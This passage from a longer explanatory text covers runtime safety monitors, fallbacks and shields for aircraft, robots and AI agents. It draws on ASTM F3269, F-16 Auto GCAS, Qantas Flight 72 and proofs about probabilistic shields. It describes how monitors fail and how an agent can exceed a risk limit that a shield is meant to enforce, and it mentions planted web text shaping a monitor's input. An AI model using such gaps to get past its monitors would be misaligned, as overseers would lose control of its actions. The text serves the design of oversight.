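With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass much closer to each other because it interfered less with their direct routes. With seven aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 feet of each other. Mehmood and colleagues tested the monitor on this case with limits of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and it prevented a collision each time. Changing the monitor's limit meant changing one number, whereas the networks would have needed retraining.

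A second set of simulations had robots crossing a circle, with a minimum separation of 1.7 units. At the eleventh step of a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots still reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other.

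Computing time limits how far ahead the monitor can simulate. A laptop simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the monitor had two seconds between decisions. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead, though several processors could share the work. If the monitor runs out of time, it can safely use the stored plan, but the agent then loses control unnecessarily.

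### Refusing, pausing, undoing and handing over

A software agent rarely has a backup controller. When a monitor vetoes a command, the usual choices are to let the agent try something else, pause it, undo what it has done, or hand the decision to a person. Any of these can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the situation.

Suppose an agent moves an online shop's database to a new server in four steps. It closes the shop to new orders, copies the database, connects the shop to the copy, and reopens the shop. If the monitor vetoes the third step, the shop stays closed. A veto is safe before the first step but unsafe once the agent has closed the shop, because only further action can reopen it. A veto is also unsafe when the danger existed before the agent acted, as with the unpatched server.

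Pausing keeps everything as it is, including whatever the agent has left open or locked. If the agent has switched off a firewall for a minute to transfer some files, a pause can leave it off all night. A pause is safe only if the system can safely stay in its present state until somebody ends the pause. Black-Box Simplex applies the same test to the end of a plan.

Undoing isn't always the safest choice, because it works only on effects that the agent can still reach. The agent can't recall an email, and the one that took a stranger off a gym's waitlist could not put them back. Undoing can also erase later changes. Once the shop has reopened on the new server, customers place orders there, and returning to the old database would lose those orders, so undoing is safe only up to the fourth step and harmful after that.

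Handing over to a person takes time, and something has to keep the system safe until the person answers. For a group of fast aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest having them all fly in circles that don't cross, to give people time to intervene. A software agent also needs a safe way to wait, so handing over is unsafe wherever pausing is unsafe. The person may also decide badly, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study did.

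The braking rule applies here too. The monitor should check that the shop can still reopen on the old database before the agent closes it, and that nobody will need to go back to the old database before the agent reopens the shop on the new one. The agent could supply a recovery plan with each risky command, and the monitor could try the plan on a copy of the system and keep the last plan that worked. But a copy has no customers and sends no real emails, so a successful trial is weaker evidence than a successful simulation with a good model of an aircraft.

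### Learning a fallback from simulated failures

When nobody can write down a suitable fallback, a language model may be able to learn one. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) criticise guardrails that respond to danger only by refusing to act, since an agent that refuses to steer a fast car can cause an accident. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, to serve as both the monitor and the fallback.

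Training takes place in a simulator that measures how far the system is from failure. In driving, this margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in shopping it is the budget minus the cart total. For each action, ReGuard learns to estimate the smallest margin the system would reach if the fallback did its best from then on. The agent's action goes ahead if its estimate is positive, but if the estimate is negative, ReGuard replaces the action with the one that has the highest estimate. ReGuard thus learns the recoverable set from experience, using text descriptions of the scene.

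In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model controlled only the steering. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8% when it steered at every step. A near-ideal comparison version, with direct access to the car's position, succeeded in 85.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning set to minimal, succeeded in 39.5%, though current models may well do better.

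ReGuard was better at driving than at monitoring. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which its own fallback went on to recover, but it missed 44% of those that needed a veto because the fallback failed. It missed them because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect other models as they drove, and compared it with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. With stopping as its fallback, that monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models. The researchers then gave the monitor a skilled fallback, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. This barely helped because, as in the braking example, the monitor often intervened too late to save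 the car.

The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The model had to bring each cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, while the three untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. In one run, a Llama model used up its removals on cheap items and left expensive ones in the cart. A test this small shows only that the method can work outside driving.

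In a third test, which is relevant to handovers, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver played by another language model. The researchers told ReGuard the correct steering action each time. The car reached its goal in 84.9% of runs with an ordinary driver, but in 53.3% with one who followed advice only when convinced it was urgent. A fallback that works through a person therefore depends on how that person responds, even when the advice is right.

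Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred, and such simulators exist for games and driving but not for most office work.

### When the fallback causes the injury

Mehmood and colleagues' examples of a safe plan include a car steering to the side of the road and stopping. This manoeuvre seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

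When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November, it said the taxi had misclassified the accident as a side collision and was programmed to respond by moving out of traffic. That would have been sensible after most side collisions. If the fallback's risk (h in the residual-harm formula) had been measured across such collisions, it would therefore have been far too low for this accident.

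A runtime check of the manoeuvre would not have helped if it had relied on the same mistaken picture of the scene. The taxi had already stopped, and keeping it there until a person had looked underneath would have avoided the dragging. But a rule that a car must always stay put after a collision would be dangerous on a railway crossing. Whether to stay or move depends on facts that the collision may have hidden from the sensors, so designers need to specify when a fallback applies and what the system should do if it cannot tell.

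## What flight control demands of an automatic override

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while someone works out what went wrong. Engineers must therefore decide before take-off when an automatic override may act, which data it may rely on, and when it must not interfere with the pilot.

### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM wrote its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) mainly with drones in mind. It describes how an aircraft can safely use a function that nobody has shown to be safe. This function can be anything that has not gone through aviation's usual checks, from a mass-produced car part to a neural network. The design resembles Simplex but adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the fallback uses them.

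| Component | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Correct or discard invalid data, check that readings are consistent with one another, and report their quality |
| Safety monitor | Watch continuously, detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and pass on commands from exactly one source at a time |
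| Recovery function (the fallback) | Use only checked data, be ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within its bounds |

The designer sets an outer bound on the aircraft's behaviour and a trigger threshold inside it. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the fallback takes over. If the aircraft crosses the outer bound, the system has failed, even if the monitor reacted. The gap between the threshold and the bound must allow for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and the standard requires the designer to quantify those delays.

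Its strictest rule concerns coverage. For each fallback, the designer works out the set of conditions R in which it will keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor the set M in which it will detect misbehaviour. Then

coverage = (R₁ or R₂ or …) and (M₁ or M₂ or …)

and the designer must make sure that the system operates only inside the coverage. Suppose a drone can make an emergency landing in winds up to 10 metres per second, and its monitor relies on a camera that works only in daylight. The drone may fly by day in winds up to 10 metres per second. A parachute that works in winds up to 15 would raise the wind limit but would not permit night flights. The formula isn't sufficient by itself, because in a wind of 12 the monitor also has to choose the parachute over the landing. The standard covers this separately by requiring the monitor to select a suitable fallback.

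In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on that standard, write that the trusted components need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed. If a failure of the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, its monitor has to meet aviation's strictest assurance level. Adding a monitor therefore shifts the required level of proof, without lowering it, to components simple enough to meet it. The makers can then redesign the autopilot with few changes to the certification.

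ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and not use a monitor to make up for a badly designed function. Neither is mandatory, so a system could meet every requirement and still interrupt its operator too often.

### What regulators accept

When ASTM published the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Nagarajan and colleagues, who included a software specialist from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote that authorities still required makers to show before flight that each component was safe. The specialist gave an example of what runtime assurance might allow: an autopilot for small aircraft that keeps learning in flight. A conventional fallback takes over if the autopilot attempts something unsafe, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the controls.

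Regulators have since moved cautiously towards machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue, and proposes to proceed step by step, but it doesn't approve any systems. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks makers to justify their data and training process. Makers can then add a runtime monitor with a conventional backup to reduce the remaining risk, but the monitor doesn't excuse them from examining the learned function itself. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on detailed rules for trustworthy AI, concentrating on systems that assist people or work alongside them.

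### How an F-16 avoids the ground

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the untrusted agent in this system. ASTM uses a system of this kind as an example and points out that a licence doesn't rule out every way a person can fail.

The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights, and its navigation system tracks its position on the map. A computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a standard recovery began now. If this path comes too close to the terrain, the computer takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time. The designers chose a single manoeuvre, rather than calculating the best escape each time, because engineers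 can verify a single manoeuvre in advance and pilots recognise it from their training.

A monitor that could only warn the pilot would have failed in an incident over Arizona in May 2016, described by Hobbs and colleagues. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Neither a recorded altitude warning in the cockpit nor three radio calls from his instructor had any effect. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

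The hardest decision was when to take over. Engineers measure this by the "time available", which is how much longer the system could wait before its recovery would just scrape the ground. A simplified calculation shows why a minimum altitude would not work as the trigger. Suppose an F-16 dives with its wings level towards flat ground at 400 knots, about 206 metres per second, and recovers with a 5g pull. Gravity offsets roughly 1g of that pull, leaving about 4g, or 39.2 metres per second squared, to curve the path upwards. The aircraft follows a circle with a radius of 206²/39.2, or about 1,080 metres, so the height it loses increases with the dive angle γ and equals 1,080 × (1 − cos γ) metres.

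| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the preceding 1.5 seconds | Height at 1.5 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 145 m | 155 m | 300 m |
| 60° | 540 m | 270 m | 810 m |

A fixed floor of 540 metres would be barely high enough for the steep dive, but in the shallow one it would interrupt the pilot nearly four seconds earlier than necessary.

The 1.5-second figure comes from a 1995 study of when pilots would act on their own. The pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began to recover when they were no longer comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. From these results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available was not a nuisance, because a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

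The system limits false vetoes in an unusual way, by waiting until an alert pilot would have pulled up. Most of the pilots it overrides are therefore unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and its vetoes are likely to be right even though nearly all low flying is deliberate. But waiting that long leaves little room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

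The requirements for Auto GCAS are, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The first means that the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The second rules out recoveries during landing and requires that the pilot have an off switch and a choice between normal protection and a mode with smaller margins for very low flying.

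Each of these exceptions means the system will fail to prevent some collisions. The designers accepted this because a recovery in the wrong circumstances could itself cause an accident, and because pilots had to be willing to leave the system on. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. If users can disable a monitor, a false veto can therefore leave them with no protection for the rest of the flight.

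In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported the latest count from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The true number may be higher, because Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gave the same figures when installations planned for 2020 were still to come. The Israeli air force is about to fit the system to its own F-16s.

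These recoveries were from dives that would very probably have ended in a crash, so they are unusually direct evidence of benefit. A count of saves leaves out the collisions the system missed and the times it intervened needlessly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of cases in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but, according to Lockheed Martin, only 26% of aircraft losses. Avoiding other aircraft needed a separate system, with nine possible manoeuvres instead of one.

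### Qantas Flight 72

Auto GCAS must not act when a supporting subsystem has failed, but the failure has to be detected first. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down sharply, and they did so again less than three minutes later. The first movement threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

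In its final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to functions meant to protect the aircraft. One guards against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The usual remedy is to lower the nose. The real angle was about 2 degrees, but some of the false readings were above 50.

The designers had expected bad readings. The aircraft had three sources for the angle of attack, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live average. This dealt with a single spike, but if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers included it in the average. With readings of 50, 2 and 2 degrees, the average of the first two is 26, which looks like a severe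 stall, even though the median is still 2.

So the aircraft had enough correct information to avoid the accident, but the trusted software that combined it was flawed. Changing the monitor's threshold would have helped little, because a false angle that large implies a stall with near certainty. Flight testing would probably not have exposed the flaw, since the investigators knew of no other dive it had caused in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus later redesigned the software.

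A monitor can also respond to doubtful data by doing nothing, as Auto GCAS does after it detects a failure. Suspending the stall protection for a few seconds would have been safe in level flight at 37,000 feet, but it might not be for an aircraft that really was about to stall near the ground. Designers therefore need a rule for bad inputs that depends on the situation, and they need to test it with difficult sequences of failures as well as single failures.

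### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software. In 2022 engineers upgraded its computers to run machine-learned agents. According to The Air Current, they left the aircraft's core safety system unchanged. This system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range.

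A proven monitor helps greatly when the agent keeps changing. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. They went from installing the first learned agents to flying dogfights against a crewed F-16 in less than a year. They began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

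Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence about the agents, because even 21 flights in a row without an intervention would be consistent with needing one every seven or eight flights. How often an agent reached one of the automatic limits would tell us more about how it behaves without supervision.

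*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. A parallel programme installed an agent from an outside supplier and, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, tested rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. Such rules matter because an agent can stay within speed and altitude limits while intercepting the wrong aircraft.

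### What carries over to software agents

Auto GCAS is safe in large part because an F-16's path over the next few seconds can be predicted from its speed, attitude and known performance. The effect of a command on an online shop's server is harder to predict because it depends on programs that other people wrote and may have changed recently. Even testing the command on a copy of the server can give misleading results.

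Instruments can also measure nearly all the data Auto GCAS needs. A monitor for the shop's agent has to track files, permissions, incoming orders and sent emails, and it often gets this information from text that the agent has written or fetched. The lesson of Flight 72 is more pressing here because the air data unit failed by accident, whereas an agent, or a stranger who plants text on a web page, can shape the monitor's input. If the agent reports that a backup has finished, the monitor should check with the backup system.

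*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for robots and vehicles that use large AI models. Each component that interprets sensor data would report how uncertain its output is, and signal when it can't produce a reliable one, so that a Simplex-style monitor can respond. This helps only if the component can detect its own uncertainty, and the faulty unit on Flight 72 sent its false readings as valid data.

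An automatic override in an aircraft can guard against a single harm, hitting the ground, with a tested remedy, pulling up. A software agent can lose data, leak data or spend money, and, as with the shop's database, the remedy for one harm may cause another. The remedy also changes with the task, so engineers can't spend years testing and perfecting a single one, as they can with a flight manoeuvre.

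Auto GCAS and an agent monitor also differ in timing. Auto GCAS can wait because a dive becomes steadily more dangerous, and the last safe moment to intervene comes after an alert pilot would have acted. A command to delete a database does no harm until it runs, and then the data are lost at once. The monitor has to decide before then, when a careless command and a sensible one may still look alike, so it will probably make more false vetoes than Auto GCAS for the same miss rate.

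Aviation requires as much assurance for a monitor as the system it monitors would have needed alone. The rule is easy to apply to AI agents, but nobody can yet provide that assurance for a language model. Under this rule, a language model can't be the only protection against an agent that could do grave damage.

The coverage rule is more practical. A company could give an agent a workspace with no network connection and save a copy of every file each minute where the agent can't reach it. The state would be a set of files, the harm would be the loss of more than a minute's work, and the fallback would be to restore the last good copy. The company could rehearse that fallback hundreds of times. Sending an email would fall outside the coverage, because no fallback can recall it. Under the ASTM rule, the agent would have to leave emails to a person, even if the company wanted the agent to answer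 them.

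## Computing harm probabilities from a known model: shields

If engineers can list every situation an agent may face and every possible result of each action, a computer can calculate each action's probability of harm before the agent starts. A monitor that uses such a list is called a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers first applied shields to computer games, whose rules are known exactly, and have only recently applied them to robots and self-driving cars.

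### Markov decision processes

The list is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probability of every possible next state. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a drone that delivers packages in a city. The states are the squares of a map, and the actions are the four directions. Wind makes the outcome uncertain, so a drone sent north might have a 95% chance of going north and a 5% chance of drifting north-east. Squares with buildings are bad states, and the harm event is reaching one of them.

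The next state can depend only on the current state and the action, so the state must include anything in the past that affects the risk of harm. For the office agent that summarised customer feedback, this includes whether it has already read the private emails. The state can leave out anything that does not affect this risk, such as the drone's destination.

### Turning a safety rule into a game

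The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2017 does not use the probabilities. It treats the agent's surroundings as an opponent who may choose any outcome the model allows, however unlikely. A designer writes a safety rule in a formal language, and a program combines the rule with the model to make a game that the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.

The program solves the game by working backwards. It starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force a move into the set, until there are none left to add. From any state outside the final set, the agent can avoid harm forever, and an action is safe if it cannot lead into the set. The states outside form a recoverable set, with optimal play as the fallback.

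One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

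The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill it. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank dry three seconds later. The program found these two limits, which are not in the safety rule, by looking ahead.

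Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, if the model is right, an agent with such a shield never breaks the rule, and the shield vetoes an action only when the opponent could force a breach after it. The miss rate and the fallback's risk in the residual-harm formula are then both zero. But that breach may require a very improbable sequence of events, so the shield can veto many actions that would almost certainly do no harm.

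### A menu or a correction

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or check the agent's chosen action and replace it only if it is unsafe. The second kind is an ordinary veto with a safe action as the fallback.

A shield that offers a menu of safe actions lets the agent choose among them, and the agent usually knows more about the task than the shield does. But the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A correcting shield, which replaces unsafe actions itself, works with any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield, but its replacement may suit the task badly. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a simulated grid with a moving obstacle, the only agent to find the best route was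 one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected.

Menus are practical only when there are few possible actions. Nobody could list every safe command for a company's server, so monitors for software agents have to evaluate proposed actions one at a time.

### Allowing a small risk

If the wind could conceivably push the drone into a building from anywhere on the map, a shield that tolerates no risk would leave it no safe action at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow actions whose risk is small enough. They first compute V(s), the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from state s within a set number of steps. The risk of action a in state s has the same form as the one-step harm probability, with V(s′) in place of P(H | s′):

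risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

This calculation also works backwards. With no steps left, V is 1 in a bad state and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, V(s) is the lowest risk of any action in s, and so on up to the full horizon.

Suppose an action leads to a safe state nine times out of ten, and otherwise to one from which the lowest achievable probability of harm is 0.15. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Suppose the best action available has a risk of 0.01 and a third has a risk of 0.03. The shield allows an action if

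factor × risk of the action ≤ risk of the best action

With a factor of 0.5, the first action passes because 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075, which is below 0.01. The shield blocks the third because 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, which is above 0.01. The agent may therefore take actions with up to twice the lowest available risk. A factor of 1 allows only the safest action, and a factor of 0 blocks nothing.

The simpler alternative is an absolute rule, which blocks any action above a fixed threshold. The two rules agree in this example if the threshold is 0.02, but they differ elsewhere:

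| Lowest available risk | Relative rule with factor 0.5 allows | Absolute rule with threshold 0.02 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only actions with no risk | Risks up to 0.02 |
| 0.01 | Risks up to 0.02 | Risks up to 0.02 |
| 0.4 | Risks up to 0.8 | Nothing |

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because it always leaves the agent at least one action, even where every action is dangerous. But the rule becomes more lenient as the danger to the agent increases. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses an absolute threshold instead. If no action meets the threshold, as in the last row of the table, the shield allows only the least risky one. This seems the better design for a veto monitor, since an agent facing a risk of 0.4 should have no latitude.

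Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must eat every dot in a maze before a ghost catches him. They estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. Which dots remain has no effect on the danger, and leaving them out reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table gives the share of games that a learning agent won during its first 300:

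| Maze | Ghosts | Won without the shield | Won with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a beginner greatly against one ghost but hardly at all against three or four, although it still raised the average score in the largest maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid encirclement. Another cause may be that, to save time, they computed the danger from each ghost separately and then combined the results. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man can escape either ghost alone by running towards the other, so the combined estimate can be low even when he is trapped.

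### Risks that add up

The calculation of V assumes that the agent will choose the least risky action from the next step onwards, but the shield doesn't enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can therefore lead to harm with high probability.

The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues gives an example in which an agent takes four steps, choosing each time between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which does harm 10% of the time. The risk over the whole run must not exceed 10%. A shield that checks each step separately allows B at the first step, because the agent could choose A from then on. If no harm has occurred, it allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that always chooses B therefore does harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

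A shield with a memory could stop an agent from using B a second time. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the memoryless rule because tracking past risks tends to make a shield conservative and hard to compute, and it penalises the agent for risks that caused no harm. That preference is reasonable in a game, but if the 10% was a promise to the public, using the memoryless rule breaks that promise.

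But would a memory be enough? Heck and colleagues proved in 2026 that it would not. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right branch. Each branch offers one harmless action and one that is certain to do harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. The agent can have four plans:

| Plan for the left branch | Plan for the right branch | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
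| Harmless | Harmless | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 |

The first three plans are within the limit, so an ideal shield would never interfere with them, and it would always stop the fourth. But if the coin sends the agent left and it proposes the harmful action, the shield has to allow it, because blocking it would interfere with the second plan. The shield also has to allow the harmful action on the right, to avoid interfering with the third plan. An agent with the fourth plan can then take the harmful action on both sides, so harm is certain. The shield fails because it observes only the branch the agent is in, while whether the action is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch.

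Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with acceptable agents. The same conflict arises at limits smaller than the example's 0.5. Suppose the limit is 1% and there are ten equally likely branches, each with a risky action that does harm 10% of the time. An agent may take the risk in any one branch, because its overall probability of harm is then 1%. An agent that takes it in all ten does harm 10% of the time. A limit of exactly zero avoids the conflict, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues could prove both properties at once.

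The proof applies to monitors that observe only the agent's past actions. A monitor could in principle run a copy of the agent in the other branch and observe what it does. That would help only with the branches someone thought to simulate, and only if the copy behaved as the original would have.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, designers have to decide which one to weaken. Heck and colleagues describe several ways of doing so.

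An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible in every branch it did not enter. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, with each step weighted by the probability of reaching it. Once a proposed action would take the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. This solves the four-step example. The first use of B adds 0.1, which is exactly the limit, and a second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. The shield still fails on the coin toss, because the harmful action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on either side, which the limit permits, and an agent with the fourth plan does harm every time. An optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it can fail to stop an unacceptable one.

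A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. After the coin toss, it allows only the harmless action whichever way the coin landed, because the agent might have done harm if it had landed the other way. This keeps every agent within the limit but makes many false vetoes.

Saturated shields lie between the two. The designer could permit the harmful action on the left and forbid it on the right, or the other way round. The designer could also let the agent choose it with a probability of at most 30% on the left and 70% on the right. Each shield keeps the probability of harm within 0.5 but would exceed that limit if it allowed anything more. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and the best one depends on what the agent needs to do.

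They have no general method of computing one, so they approach it step by step. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has tried to make. It permits each choice if even the worst agent the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The order matters because permitting one choice can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful one later.

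The program can also build the shield while the agent works, but it has to wait until the end of a run to grant new permissions. In the coin-toss example, a shield that granted permissions during the run would permit the harmful action on whichever side the coin toss led to, which amounts to permitting it on both sides.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks, with three agents and three limits for each. The table shows three results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of harm, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The "local rule" resembles Jansen and colleagues' rule but allows a fixed difference in risk instead of a ratio.

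| Shield | Slippery corridor | Drone, small map | Drone, large map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| No risk allowed | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 16.0% |
| Local rule | 12.5%, 73.5% | 24.0%, all | 13.9%, 91.5% |
| Built during use | 12.5%, 93.6% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 19.7%, 73.3% |
| Built from a log | 12.5%, 96.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without any shield, yet the shield that allowed no risk blocked 98% of its actions. On the small map, the local rule allowed every action and left the agent above the limit. On the large map, the same rule did better than the new shields on both risk and actions blocked, so a rule without a guarantee is not always worse in practice. But the local rule is unpredictable. With it, the agent exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit, which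 cannot happen with the shields built from a log.

The optimistic shield had no advantage over the local rule on these tasks, and the pessimistic shield was about as strict as allowing no risk. The new shields answered at least 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for many uses, but the largest model had only about 87,000 states.

### Errors in the model

All these guarantees hold only if the model is accurate. Wrong probabilities can make a shield let through actions that it should block, but an outcome missing from the model is worse. Alshiekh and colleagues' method requires the shield to work only in environments that match the model, so it counts the game as won if something happens that the model rules out. From then on, every action counts as safe, and a shield built exactly this way would stop vetoing as soon as such an event occurred. A shield can avoid this by treating any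 observation that the model rules out as an alarm and switching to a fallback that doesn't depend on the model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shield that allows no risk needs only a complete list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities. If the list also includes outcomes that can't happen, the shield vetoes more actions than necessary but remains safe. Not needing probabilities makes the model much easier to write for a machine whose failures are known but whose failure rates are not. A shield that allows a small risk still needs the probabilities.

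Another approach is to assign probabilities to the parts of the world that engineers understand and treat the rest as an opponent. Pranger and Könighofer's software can compute shields for such mixed models. For example, the model might take wind probabilities from weather records but let a second drone do anything physically possible. The shield stays valid even if the second drone's pilot flies badly, but it also keeps the agent well away from harmless traffic.

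Some researchers have the system learn the model from experience instead. Heck and colleagues mention methods that build an approximate model while the agent trains, and others that adapt it to new data. They add that their own guarantees would still hold if the learned model's accuracy were guaranteed. This is hard to ensure where harm is rare, since the system can learn how often an action leads to disaster only from disasters or from something that reliably predicts them. Where several models fit the data equally well, a monitor can weigh them all, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does.

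### Hidden states

Using a shield also requires knowing the agent's current state, which may be uncertain. Carr and colleagues handle this by tracking every state consistent with what the agent has observed and done. An action is safe only if it leaves the agent able to avoid harm from every state it might then be in. In their example, switching on a light is fine unless there is a gas leak, so the shield keeps the light off until a leak has been ruled out.

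This can be very restrictive. Suppose a robot is at one of two junctions that look identical, and it must turn left at the first and right at the second. It would have a safe turn if it knew which junction it was at, but without knowing, it has none. The shield therefore has to keep the robot from getting lost, which means vetoing actions several steps before any danger appears.

Carr and colleagues also considered telling the agent which states it might be in, without vetoing any actions. This made learning easier but did not ensure safety. The information concerns the past, so the agent still had to learn by trial and error which actions lead to harm.

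### Models too large to solve

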